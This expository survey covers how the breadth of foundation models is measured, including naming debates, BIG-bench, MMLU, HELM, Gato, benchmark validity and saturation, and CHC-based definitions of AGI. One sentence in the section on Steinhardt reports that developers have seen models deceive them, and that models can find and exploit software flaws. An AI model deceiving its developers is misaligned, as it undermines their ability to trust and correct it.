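The Stanford researchers considered many names. "Language model" was too narrow because some of these models handled images, code or proteins, and "self-supervised model" described only the training. They also rejected "general-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model", which conveyed the range of uses but not that the models were unfinished. A foundation is something people build on and isn't much use by itself. In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang recalled weeks of debate and a tournament between candidate names, including "polymodel" and "pluripotent model".

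Bommasani and colleagues also meant the word "foundation" as a warning, since a building with a bad foundation may collapse. They wrote that they could not yet tell whether the new foundations were trustworthy. But readers could easily take the name as praise, and several critics did.

The term "foundation model" emphasizes that the model is unfinished, which fits BERT better than later chatbots. Developers now do much of the adaptation before release, for example through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests. Most users never see the pretrained model. Companies still build products on the released version, so "foundation" remains a fair description, but it no longer implies that the model needs further fine-tuning to be useful.

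### The critics and Stanford's reply

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, objected that intelligence needs grounding, meaning a connection between words and the world they describe. He listed perception, interaction, physical action and common-sense physics among the important parts of AI. In October 2021, Bommasani and Liang agreed that grounding mattered but replied that foundation models didn't have to be language models. CLIP, for example, had learned from pairs of images and captions, and MERLOT from YouTube videos with transcripts.

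Part of Malik's objection, that models learn about the world only through writing, no longer holds. Leading models now accept images as well as text, and many also handle sound or video. The part about physical action still holds. Recognizing a cup in a photograph is a different task from picking it up, and text and image tests don't measure the ability to pick it up, however many tests there are.

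Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, long-standing critics of purely statistical AI, argued that models without a dependable understanding of the world were too unreliable to serve as a foundation for anything. Bommasani and Liang answered that "foundation" did not mean "foundational", and that they weren't proposing these models as the basis of AI as a whole. They accepted that existing foundations were shaky and suggested combining the models with methods based on explicit rules and logic, where a model's quick guess could guide a slower, more careful search.

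That reply conceded most of the point about reliability and disputed only what the name implied. The critics' case about ability has weakened since then, because current frontier models do advanced mathematics, whereas GPT-3 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Their case about reliability is stronger, because models' abilities are still uneven across tasks.

Jacob Steinhardt, in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, accepted the report's two themes, emergence and homogenization, but complained that it hadn't followed them through. He used "emergence" more narrowly, for a change in kind that results from a change in amount, as when ice melts. One of his examples was GPT-3's arithmetic. The version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full model got 80.2%. Steinhardt expected more such jumps, perhaps including the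 ability to hack computers or deceive people. He argued that homogenization would slow the response to them because so many systems would depend on models that were hard to change.

Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring, because Brown and colleagues gave no credit for a partly correct sum. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 45% of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole answer right only 9% of the time, because 0.45³ is about 0.09. If its accuracy per digit rises to 93%, it will get 80% of the answers right. Roughly doubling the accuracy per digit therefore raises the test score almost ninefold.

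Steinhardt's practical point still holds despite this, because people care about correct sums and working cyberattacks, and half-correct ones are of little use. His forecasts have also been largely accurate. Models can now find and exploit software flaws, and developers have reported cases of models deceiving them. A list of tasks for measuring breadth can therefore go out of date quickly, and the most important additions may be tasks no one thought to test. Steinhardt's worry about slow institutions also remains valid. He estimated that a new capability took between six months and five years to become widespread, while institutions often took years or decades to respond.

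Stanford's reply repeated the original definition, including the "wide range of downstream tasks", and added no way to count them.

### "Frontier model" and "general-purpose AI"

The term "frontier model" became common in 2023, as governments took an interest in foundation models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum that July, and in November the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of "frontier AI". People needed a term for the few most capable models, where new dangers would probably appear first, because "foundation model" also covered hundreds of older and weaker ones.

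The term "general-purpose AI" came into use largely through European law. Negotiators began adding it to drafts of the EU's AI Act in late 2021, a few months after the Stanford researchers had rejected "general-purpose model" as a name. The European Parliament preferred "foundation model" in its 2023 draft, but the final 2024 law regulates "general-purpose AI models" and sets its own test for what counts as one.

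The terms overlap, and many writers use them interchangeably, but they classify models differently. "Foundation model" describes how developers train a model and what others can build from it, "general-purpose" its range of tasks, and "frontier" how it compares with its rivals at the time. A model trained on millions of protein sequences can be a foundation model for biology without being general-purpose in the ordinary sense. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but isn't one now, although it can do the same tasks as before.

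## Counting tasks by collecting them: BIG-bench and other large benchmarks

The Stanford definition requires a "wide range" of tasks but doesn't specify how many. Other researchers quantified breadth by collecting tasks, running models on them and reporting how many tasks they had collected. OpenAI tested GPT-3 on a few dozen datasets in 2020. In 2022, researchers published collections of 204, 604 and 1,616 tasks. Claims that a model can do "hundreds of tasks" are often based on collections like these.

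### How BIG-bench got its tasks

The Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, or BIG-bench, grew out of the *Workshop on Enormous Language Models* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. The organisers asked for tasks instead of the usual papers, and wanted ones that people thought would measure "uniquely human or particularly challenging capabilities". Teams at Google and OpenAI promised to run the tasks on their best models, so people who couldn't afford to train a huge model could still take part. The benchmark's name refers to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation.

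Anyone could submit a task. The simplest tasks were files of inputs and correct outputs, but contributors could also write a Python program that queried the model and scored its replies. Reviewers judged each submission on ten criteria. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a book by students at LMU Munich, one criterion required contributors to explain why the ability was worth measuring. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that a task had to make sense to people, be unsolved by current models and be "not solvable by memorizing the internet". The accepted tasks include guessing a film from a row of emojis, finding the winning move in a chess position and playing a role in a mock trial.

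Contributors also tagged their tasks with keywords, such as "arithmetic" or "common sense". A task can have several keywords, so the number of tasks under each keyword adds up to more than the total number of tasks. The keywords help people find tasks, but anyone who wants to use them to divide the tasks into categories and count them must first choose one keyword for each task.

The BIG-bench paper and its online repository give different task totals. Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022) reported 204 tasks when the paper came out. The 2023 journal version also had 204, although *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts its author count at 450, up from 444. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) counted 213 tasks in the repository. The extra nine were probably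 added after publication, since the BIG-bench team had said it would keep accepting submissions.

The entry rules make BIG-bench a poor sample of what people ask language models to do. Reviewers wanted tasks that models could not yet fully solve, which was reasonable for a project that aimed to forecast future abilities. As a result, a model's pass rate on BIG-bench is not a suitable general measure of breadth, and it probably understates the share of ordinary language tasks the model can do.

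### Cutting the list to 23 tasks or splitting it into 313

Researchers have since divided BIG-bench in several ways. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) wanted to predict models' scores from earlier results. They excluded tasks written as programs, as well as subtasks that had fewer than 100 examples or on which every model scored zero. This left 134 tasks, some of which had several subtasks, such as two-digit subtraction. There were 313 subtasks in total, and Ye and colleagues called each of them a task for the rest of the paper.

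Mirac Suzgun and colleagues put together BIG-Bench Hard in 2022 to find what models could not do. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists their rules. They excluded tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores, or answers that a computer couldn't mark by multiple choice or exact match. They then removed every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. This left 23 tasks with 6,511 questions.

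If the average human rater is the bar for competence, measured breadth depends heavily on which of these lists is used. Suzgun and colleagues reported that the best model in the BIG-bench paper passed 65% of the tasks. It passed none of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, because they had removed every task it could pass. When they asked models to write out their reasoning before answering, Google's PaLM passed 10 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard and OpenAI's Codex passed 17, or 74%. The bar was fairly demanding, since the human raters could search the internet.

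### What other collections count as a task

The 57 tasks in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, are school and professional subjects such as US history, abstract algebra and professional law. Every question is multiple choice with four options, so the instructions and scoring rule stay the same and only the inputs change. MMLU covers a wide range of knowledge but only one kind of activity, and a model could pass all 57 subjects without writing a sentence. An average over all the questions also weights the subjects unequally, because professional law has 1,534 of the 14,042 test questions and abstract algebra has 100.

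*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors, some of them students doing a class project. Each task has a written definition, averaging 57 words, and most have examples of right and wrong answers. Reviewers checked that an average speaker of the language could do each task from the instructions alone, and tasks typically went through four to six rounds of revision.

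Contributors could make more than one task from the same dataset. A dataset of questions and answers might supply one task of answering the questions, another of paraphrasing them and a third of rating their quality. Wang and colleagues counted these as separate tasks, but when they trained a model on some tasks and tested it on others, they excluded from training any task that came from the same dataset as a test task.

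HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford released in 2022, is divided into scenarios. Each scenario combines a task, such as question answering, with a domain, such as Wikipedia articles, and a language. HELM had 16 core scenarios covering six tasks. MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues counted as 57 tasks, was one of the 16 scenarios.

Liang and colleagues also scored models on seven metrics where possible, including accuracy, toxicity of output and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model can pass a scenario on accuracy and fail it on calibration, so the number of scenarios it passes depends on the metric. HELM made models easier to compare. Before it, developers had tested the major models on an average of only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and two models might have been tested on hardly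 any of the same ones.

Gato, the DeepMind network that Scott Reed and colleagues introduced in 2022, was trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. But 596 of the tasks involved controlling something, nearly always in a simulation, and 254 of those were levels of a single 3D environment called DeepMind Lab. Another 110 came from four versions of the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies. The versions differed in their physical settings and in whether Gato saw images.

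Grouping Gato's control tasks by simulator or robot would reduce them to about a dozen. Reed and colleagues had good reason to list them separately, because a network that can run with one set of legs may fall over with another. They reported that Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, or about 75%. This is a fairly low standard, and the expert was usually another AI system trained for that task. By task count, Gato looks about three times as broad as a model that can do everything in BIG-bench, although BIG-bench covers many more subjects.

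| Collection | What counts as one task | Total | Another way to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School or professional subject | 57 | 1 scenario in HELM |
| BIG-bench | Accepted submission | 204 | 313 subtasks in 134 of the tasks |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Written instruction with examples | 1,616 | 76 task types |
| HELM (core) | Task, domain and language together | 16 | 6 tasks |
| Gato | Simulated environment, game level or dataset | 604 | About a dozen simulators and robots, plus 8 datasets |

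### Counting one collection three ways

Super-NaturalInstructions is a good test of granularity because Wang and colleagues labelled each task by type, language and subject domain. Its 1,616 tasks belong to 76 types, such as question answering and text rewriting, and cover 55 languages. Suppose a model does every English task perfectly and fails the 576 tasks that involve other languages:

| Unit | Total | Passed | Breadth |
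|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 1,616 | 1,040 | 64% |
| Language | 55 | 1 | 2% |
| Task type | 76 | Up to 76 | Up to 100% |

The figure for task types would be 100% if every type included an English task and one pass were enough for the whole type. If the evaluator required a pass on every task in a type, any type with a non-English task would fail. All of these percentages are correct, but a publisher in Nairobi who needs Swahili would care about the language count, while an English-speaking office would care more about the task types.

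Evaluators often merge categories just to make results easier to read. *WildBench* (2024) tests models on requests from real users. It sorts the requests into 12 categories, then merges these into five groups, putting mathematics with data analysis and reasoning with planning. A model that is good at calculation but bad at interpreting data could pass the combined mathematics and data analysis group on its average score, as the hypothetical model in the opening section did with translation.

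Uuk and colleagues considered BIG-bench, among other lists, as a way for European regulators to count "distinct tasks". They asked for tasks that overlap as little as possible and are abstract enough to be meaningful but not too vague to apply. These criteria would rule out counting the same task twice under two names, but they don't help much in choosing between 1,616 instructions and 76 types, since both lists are usable. Overlap can also be hard to see from the task descriptions. Ye and colleagues found a subset of BIG-bench a third the size of BIG-Bench Hard that was just as informative about a new model's scores on the other tasks.

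### Can any list stand for general ability?

Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can stand for general ability, and their argument applies to long lists of tasks as well as short ones. To treat a score as evidence of general ability, a benchmark's builders would need an account of what general ability is and a reason to think their tasks cover it. Raji and colleagues looked at two benchmarks that had been used this way, ImageNet for vision and GLUE for language, and found no such account behind either. Adding more tasks chosen in the same way would not have supplied one.

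Raji and colleagues also worried that once a field accepts a benchmark as its measure of general progress, researchers concentrate on raising the score, and companies can cite it to support untested uses. They wanted benchmarks with narrower, clearly stated purposes, alongside other methods such as systematic tests of behaviour. CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, is a good example of such testing. A tester lists specific language abilities and checks each one in up to three ways: with simple cases, with changes to the input that should not affect the answer, and with changes that should alter it in a known direction.

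The BIG-bench team shared some of these complaints. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning*, they argued that existing benchmarks had short useful lives, mostly tested things that models were already known to do, and often relied on labels from non-experts. They therefore let experts in any field submit tasks and kept the list open, which makes the benchmark more likely to test abilities the organisers had not thought of. But the list is still finite at any given time, and which tasks are added depends on what contributors find interesting.

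Liang and colleagues had a better reply in HELM, which let readers see what it left out. They first laid out the space of possible scenarios and metrics, then chose a subset and said what was missing, such as question answering in neglected dialects of English. However, they took their initial list of tasks from the subject areas of a 2022 conference on language processing, so a task that no researcher in that field studies would not appear even as a gap.

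The large collections provide some evidence for Raji and colleagues' argument. Wang and colleagues noted that their tasks had little overlap with BIG-bench. Both teams had publicly invited contributions, and together they gathered about 1,800 tasks. The small overlap suggests that neither collection was close to covering the full range of tasks.

### Construct validity and the review of 445 benchmarks

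Construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is said to measure, comes from psychology. Psychologists needed the concept because they can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly and compare it with the test score, so they gather several kinds of indirect evidence. Content validity, for example, is whether the test covers all the important parts of the ability. Predictive validity is whether scores forecast later performance, and discriminant validity is whether the test does more than repeat the results of tests for something else.

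All three matter for counts of tasks. A long list can have poor content validity if it leaves out whole areas of work, as MMLU leaves out all writing. It has poor discriminant validity if several of its entries measure much the same thing. This may well happen with language models, since Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 between scores on twelve current benchmarks.

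*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark builders deal with construct validity. The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, three covered from 2018 and three from 2020. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, they answered 21 questions about the ability tested, the tasks, the scoring and the authors' claims.

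Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

The most important finding for measures of breadth is that the builders of just 17.1% of the benchmarks chose any test items at random from a defined set of possibilities, while those of 12.3% used only material that was easy to get. Without random selection, a pass rate of 80% on a benchmark is no reason to expect 80% on similar items from elsewhere. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work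 with by hand, so a model's score may not predict how it will do with larger ones.

These percentages are estimates, because some of the questions called for judgement. When a second reviewer assessed a random sample of 46 articles, the agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also counts every article equally, regardless of how many people use its benchmark. Even so, errors of a few percentage points would not change the overall pattern.

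### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. This often happens quickly. Models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, for example, in less than 18 months. GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU in 2020, and by 2024 the leading models were scoring about 90%. They couldn't go much higher because 6.5% of the questions had errors, according to a later estimate.

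Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They took the five best scores on each, from s₁ down to s₅, and compared the gap between top and bottom with its standard error (SE), the amount by which chance alone might typically change it:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error was 3.4 points, so R was about 0.3 and the index 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts, the gap among the top five was 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

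Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Saturation tended to be lower in benchmarks with more questions and somewhat higher in older ones. Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference, although only four of the benchmarks had secret questions.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error. They treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its number of questions, to stop a few enormous test sets from dominating the results. MATH-500 therefore counted as having about 22 questions. With all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index would fall from 0.92 to 0.14, which is low saturation on their scale. When they tried using the full sizes, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band. The ranking from most to least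 saturated hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than the total.

BIG-bench was not among the 60 benchmarks because too few recent models had results on it. BIG-Bench Hard was, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as unsaturated. But researchers at Google DeepMind had published a replacement, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, in 2025 because the leading models were getting near-perfect scores on many of the original tasks. Both can be true because the index measures only how far apart the top five scores are, and models' average scores can stay far apart after they have solved many of the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues' examples also use scores from 2025 models, so some benchmarks that could separate those models may be saturated now. Stanford has also replaced HELM's core scenarios. A 2025 version, HELM Capabilities, has five scenarios, including WildBench and a harder form of MMLU.

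Replacing old tasks changes what a count of tasks means. Suppose a model passes 150 of 200 tasks, for a measured breadth of 75%. The maintainers then drop 100 tasks that all the leading models pass. The same model now passes 50 of 100, so its measured breadth falls to 50%, although it can do everything it could before. There is good reason to drop solved tasks when ranking models, because they no longer affect the order, but a measure of breadth should keep them because the model can still do them.

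A benchmark can also be saturated even if models haven't mastered the task. On LiveBench, whose maintainers regularly replace the questions, the top five models scored around 79%, within about one point of each other, giving an index of 0.99. All five would pass if the threshold were 70%, but none would if it were 85%.

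## Counting human abilities: cognitive test batteries applied to language models

Raji and colleagues wanted the builders of general benchmarks to start from an account of what general ability is. Psychologists have spent about a century trying to work out how many separate mental abilities people have, and they have offered several such accounts. Since 2025, some AI researchers have used lists of human abilities as categories for measuring an AI system's breadth.

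### From seven abilities to 180

Psychologists can't observe a mental ability directly, so they give many people a range of tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. If people who know many words also tend to understand difficult passages, a single verbal ability may explain both. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding these patterns, and a factor is an underlying ability that the patterns suggest.

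In the 1930s L. L. Thurstone of the University of Chicago used the method on a set of 57 tests. Charles Spearman had proposed a single general intelligence, but Thurstone came to favour seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number facility, spatial ability, memory, perceptual speed and induction (finding a rule that fits a set of examples). Holzinger and Harman (1938) analysed the same 57 tests by a different method and found very similar groups. Thurstone (1941) reported in *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* that perceptual speed had appeared again in a new set of tests but that its nature was still uncertain.

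The seven abilities also overlapped. *Factorial analysis of Thurstone's seven primary abilities* (1943) reports a further factor analysis of the seven ability scores of 170 first-year engineering students who took Thurstone's tests. It produced only four factors: a general one, reasoning, verbal ability and, tentatively, memory.

J. P. Guilford, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, arrived at a much larger total by drawing up his list in advance. In his model, every ability is a mental operation, such as memory, applied to a kind of content, such as symbols, to give a kind of product, such as a class of things. Five operations, four contents and six products give 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 abilities. Guilford later split one kind of content into visual and auditory, which made 150. In *Some Changes in the Structure-of-Intellect Model* (1988), he split memory into recording and retention,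 which made 180. Each split added 30 abilities, whether or not anyone had a test for each of them.

Guilford's team designed tests for many of these abilities and reported finding more than 100 of them, but critics objected to the statistics. Guilford thought the abilities were largely independent because many of the correlations in his data from US Air Force personnel were close to zero. A later reanalysis attributed the near-zero correlations to methodological errors and found that the correlations were positive.

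His method also made it easy to confirm the model. Factors can be rotated without changing the data, just as the grid on a map can be turned without moving any towns. Guilford rotated his factors to match his model as closely as the data allowed. In 1973 John Horn and J. R. Knapp did the same with randomly generated models, which fitted about as well as Guilford's.

Guilford's model received more support in a later test. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) compares it with an alternative on seven of his data sets. Neither model fitted when the abilities had to be independent, but Guilford's did better when they could be correlated. His categories may therefore have captured something real, though not 120 separate abilities.

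### Carroll's three levels

In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of hundreds of data sets from decades of research. He called Guilford's model "a somewhat eccentric aberration" and proposed one with three levels. According to *Giftedness*, a review of theories of intelligence, Carroll's model has general intelligence at the top, eight broad abilities in the middle and more than 70 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge and visual perception.

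Carroll's model helps explain why the earlier totals were so far apart. The same test results can be described as one ability, eight or more than 70, depending on the level of the model. The count also depends on the tests, since factor analysis can't detect an ability that nobody tested, and several nearly identical tests can produce a separate narrow factor. Thurstone counted the factors that emerged from a limited set of tests, while Guilford's total included every combination his model allowed.

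Raymond Cattell and John Horn had independently reached a list of broad abilities much like Carroll's. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts how the two models came to share the name "Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory". The test designer Richard Woodcock suggested the name to Horn and Carroll in 1999 because people working on two overlapping test projects needed a common term. McGrew compares the result to an arranged marriage. Horn thought general intelligence was only a statistical abstraction, whereas Carroll thought it might have a biological basis. Both men were annoyed that the name implied they agreed. McGrew now prefers the plural "CHC theories".

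Critics have also called the evidence for CHC theory circular, because test designers used the theory to build tests and then used the results to support it. McGrew, who worked on some of those tests, agrees that this was a fair criticism in the early years. He cites a later analysis of six test batteries, with data from more than 3,900 people, that supported the theory's classification of 65 out of 66 tests. This is good evidence for the groupings, but the number of broad abilities is still changing. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes a recent version with 17, three of them unconfirmed, and reports that leading experts think there may be as many as 20.

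### Scoring GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned CHC theory into a test for machines. It defines AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated person. The 33 authors include McGrew and also Gary Marcus, who had argued that foundation models were too unreliable to build on.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their ten domains from CHC theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) starts from an earlier list by McGrew of 16 broad abilities and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They also split long-term memory, a single ability on that list, into storage and retrieval. Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, so a perfect score is 100%.

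The definition has no fixed set of questions. It describes kinds of task, with examples, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. If the definition names a dataset, a high score on it is usually necessary for credit but not sufficient. This makes the definition harder to train for and slower to go out of date. The drawback is that two graders can reach different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept. Their own grades were:

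| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
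| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| *Total* | | *27* | *57* |

The paper gives GPT-5's total as 57% in one place and 58% in another. The difference is in working memory, where the summary shows 5 points but the detailed scores add up to 4.

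These totals are averages, so they don't show how many domains a model has mastered. If mastery means earning at least 70% of the points in a domain, GPT-5 has mastered four of the ten and GPT-4 has mastered one. If it means full marks, GPT-5 has mastered only two (mathematics, and reading and writing), a breadth of 20%. Hendrycks and colleagues also report scores for 47 narrower abilities, such as algebra and planning. GPT-5 has full marks in 21 of these, or 45%, so its measured breadth more than doubles when the finer list is used.

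Full marks require mastering everything on the list, and many people with degrees would fall short, so GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it has 57% of an average adult's abilities. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier attempts to measure AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The examples are also specific to English, and the general knowledge questions cover only some subjects.

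Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. They have not published a total for any model released in 2026.

### The zero for memory

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and remember it later. GPT-5 could use anything in the current conversation, but the tests measure recall of things from earlier that day, the day before or the previous weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI, because a system without such memory has to learn its user's situation again each time.

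Developers can work around the problem by giving a model a very long input, such as an entire codebase, or by letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness. They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They would prefer a system that keeps adjusting its parameters as it gains experience.

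It is unclear how they would grade a chatbot that saves notes and reads them the next day. The chatbot might pass the recall tests, and the definition is supposed to depend on whether a system can do the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists the treatment of memory among the choices that CHC theory leaves to the evaluator, along with the weights and the way of combining scores. Burnell and colleagues explicitly make the opposite choice and would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and users never use the model on its own. They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Testing the whole system seems right for measuring what users can get done, but the result should then be labeled with the name of the system, not just the model.

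### Arithmetic and geometric means

A system that scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of (9 × 90 + 0) ÷ 10 = 81%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because one score is zero. Strengths make up for weaknesses much less in a geometric mean than in an arithmetic one. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% on their own total and still be badly impaired. They recommend publishing all ten scores.

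Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable number p:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. The calculation uses the 58% version of GPT-5's scores:

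| Model | Arithmetic mean | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because one of its domain scores, for memory, is zero. Fourati replaced zeros with a very small number to keep the formulas from failing, and the published geometric mean of 16 matches a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, the geometric mean would be 39 and the overall measure would rise from 24 to about 36. Nobody can measure memory to within a millionth of full marks, so the choice of floor is close to arbitrary. The range of p is also a choice, and a range from 0 to 1 would give a higher result.

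Fourati argues that mental abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness limits the whole system, as the weakest part can limit a machine. Fourati also cites GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%, closer to its 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the percentage on a benchmark depends on how hard its designers made the questions, and there is no reason to expect it to match an average over ten domains.

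The geometric mean can also give absurd results for people. A deaf mathematician might score zero for auditory processing, and would then have a geometric mean of zero whatever their other scores. Small changes near zero also have large effects. If the system with one zero raised that score to 10%, its arithmetic mean would rise from 81% to 82%, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to 72%. Fourati found that raising GPT-5's memory storage score to 30% substantially increased the overall measure. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 58% to 61%.

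Averaging also hides gaps inside each domain. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning despite a zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback on each attempt. Fourati recalculated the domain with a weighted geometric mean, again with a floor, and got 19%. Auditory processing fell from 60% to nearly zero because GPT-5 scored zero for rhythm and for judging music. That figure is a poor guide for a user who wants transcripts, since GPT-5 got full marks for speech recognition.

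### Ten faculties compared with a human sample

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a different set of ten abilities. They drew on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models as well as test scores. Eight of the abilities are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several basic abilities.

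Their procedure has three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each ability. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, the questions should be secret, and an independent party should check the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks to provide the human baseline, with the same instructions and the same access to tools.
3. Evaluators work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each ability and report the ten percentages as a profile.

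Burnell and colleagues describe three possible results rather than combining the ten percentages: a system may fall below the human median on at least one ability, beat the median on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten. The weakest ability determines the result, so a high score on one ability can't make up for a low score on another.

Few people would score above the median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the real share would be higher. But even if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. A system could therefore miss this standard and still have a better profile than most people in the sample.

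DeepMind's framework has not yet produced a score for a real system, since the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. When it was published, five of its ten abilities had no adequate test: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five, where the gaps were largest.

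### Fourteen domains and 91 subskills

Fang and colleagues at Fudan University set out to organize research on language models and did not try to define AGI. They took candidate abilities from psychology and neuroscience textbooks, and ten research assistants then searched 50 years of academic literature for definitions and tests. The team merged overlapping abilities and dropped those that had no counterpart in a model's behaviour, such as fine motor control. This left 91 subskills in 14 domains, which they arranged in three layers:

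| Layer | Domains |
|---|---|
| Primitive | Perception, attention, memory |
| Constructed | Language meaning, language use in context, reasoning, emotion, theory of mind |
| Integrative | Metacognition, social reasoning, planning and decision-making, creativity, cultural competence, moral reasoning |

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Fang and colleagues put an ability in a higher layer if it develops later in people or builds on abilities in a lower one. Moral reasoning, for instance, often requires judging what someone intended. They have not tested whether the same dependencies hold in models.

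They used the taxonomy to classify 15,934 papers on language models from four conferences between 2023 and 2025. About 22% studied language meaning and 21% studied reasoning, while six of the 14 domains each appeared in fewer than 2% of papers. In most domains, one subskill appeared in at least 90% of that domain's papers, so even a well-studied domain may have subskills that hardly anyone has tested.

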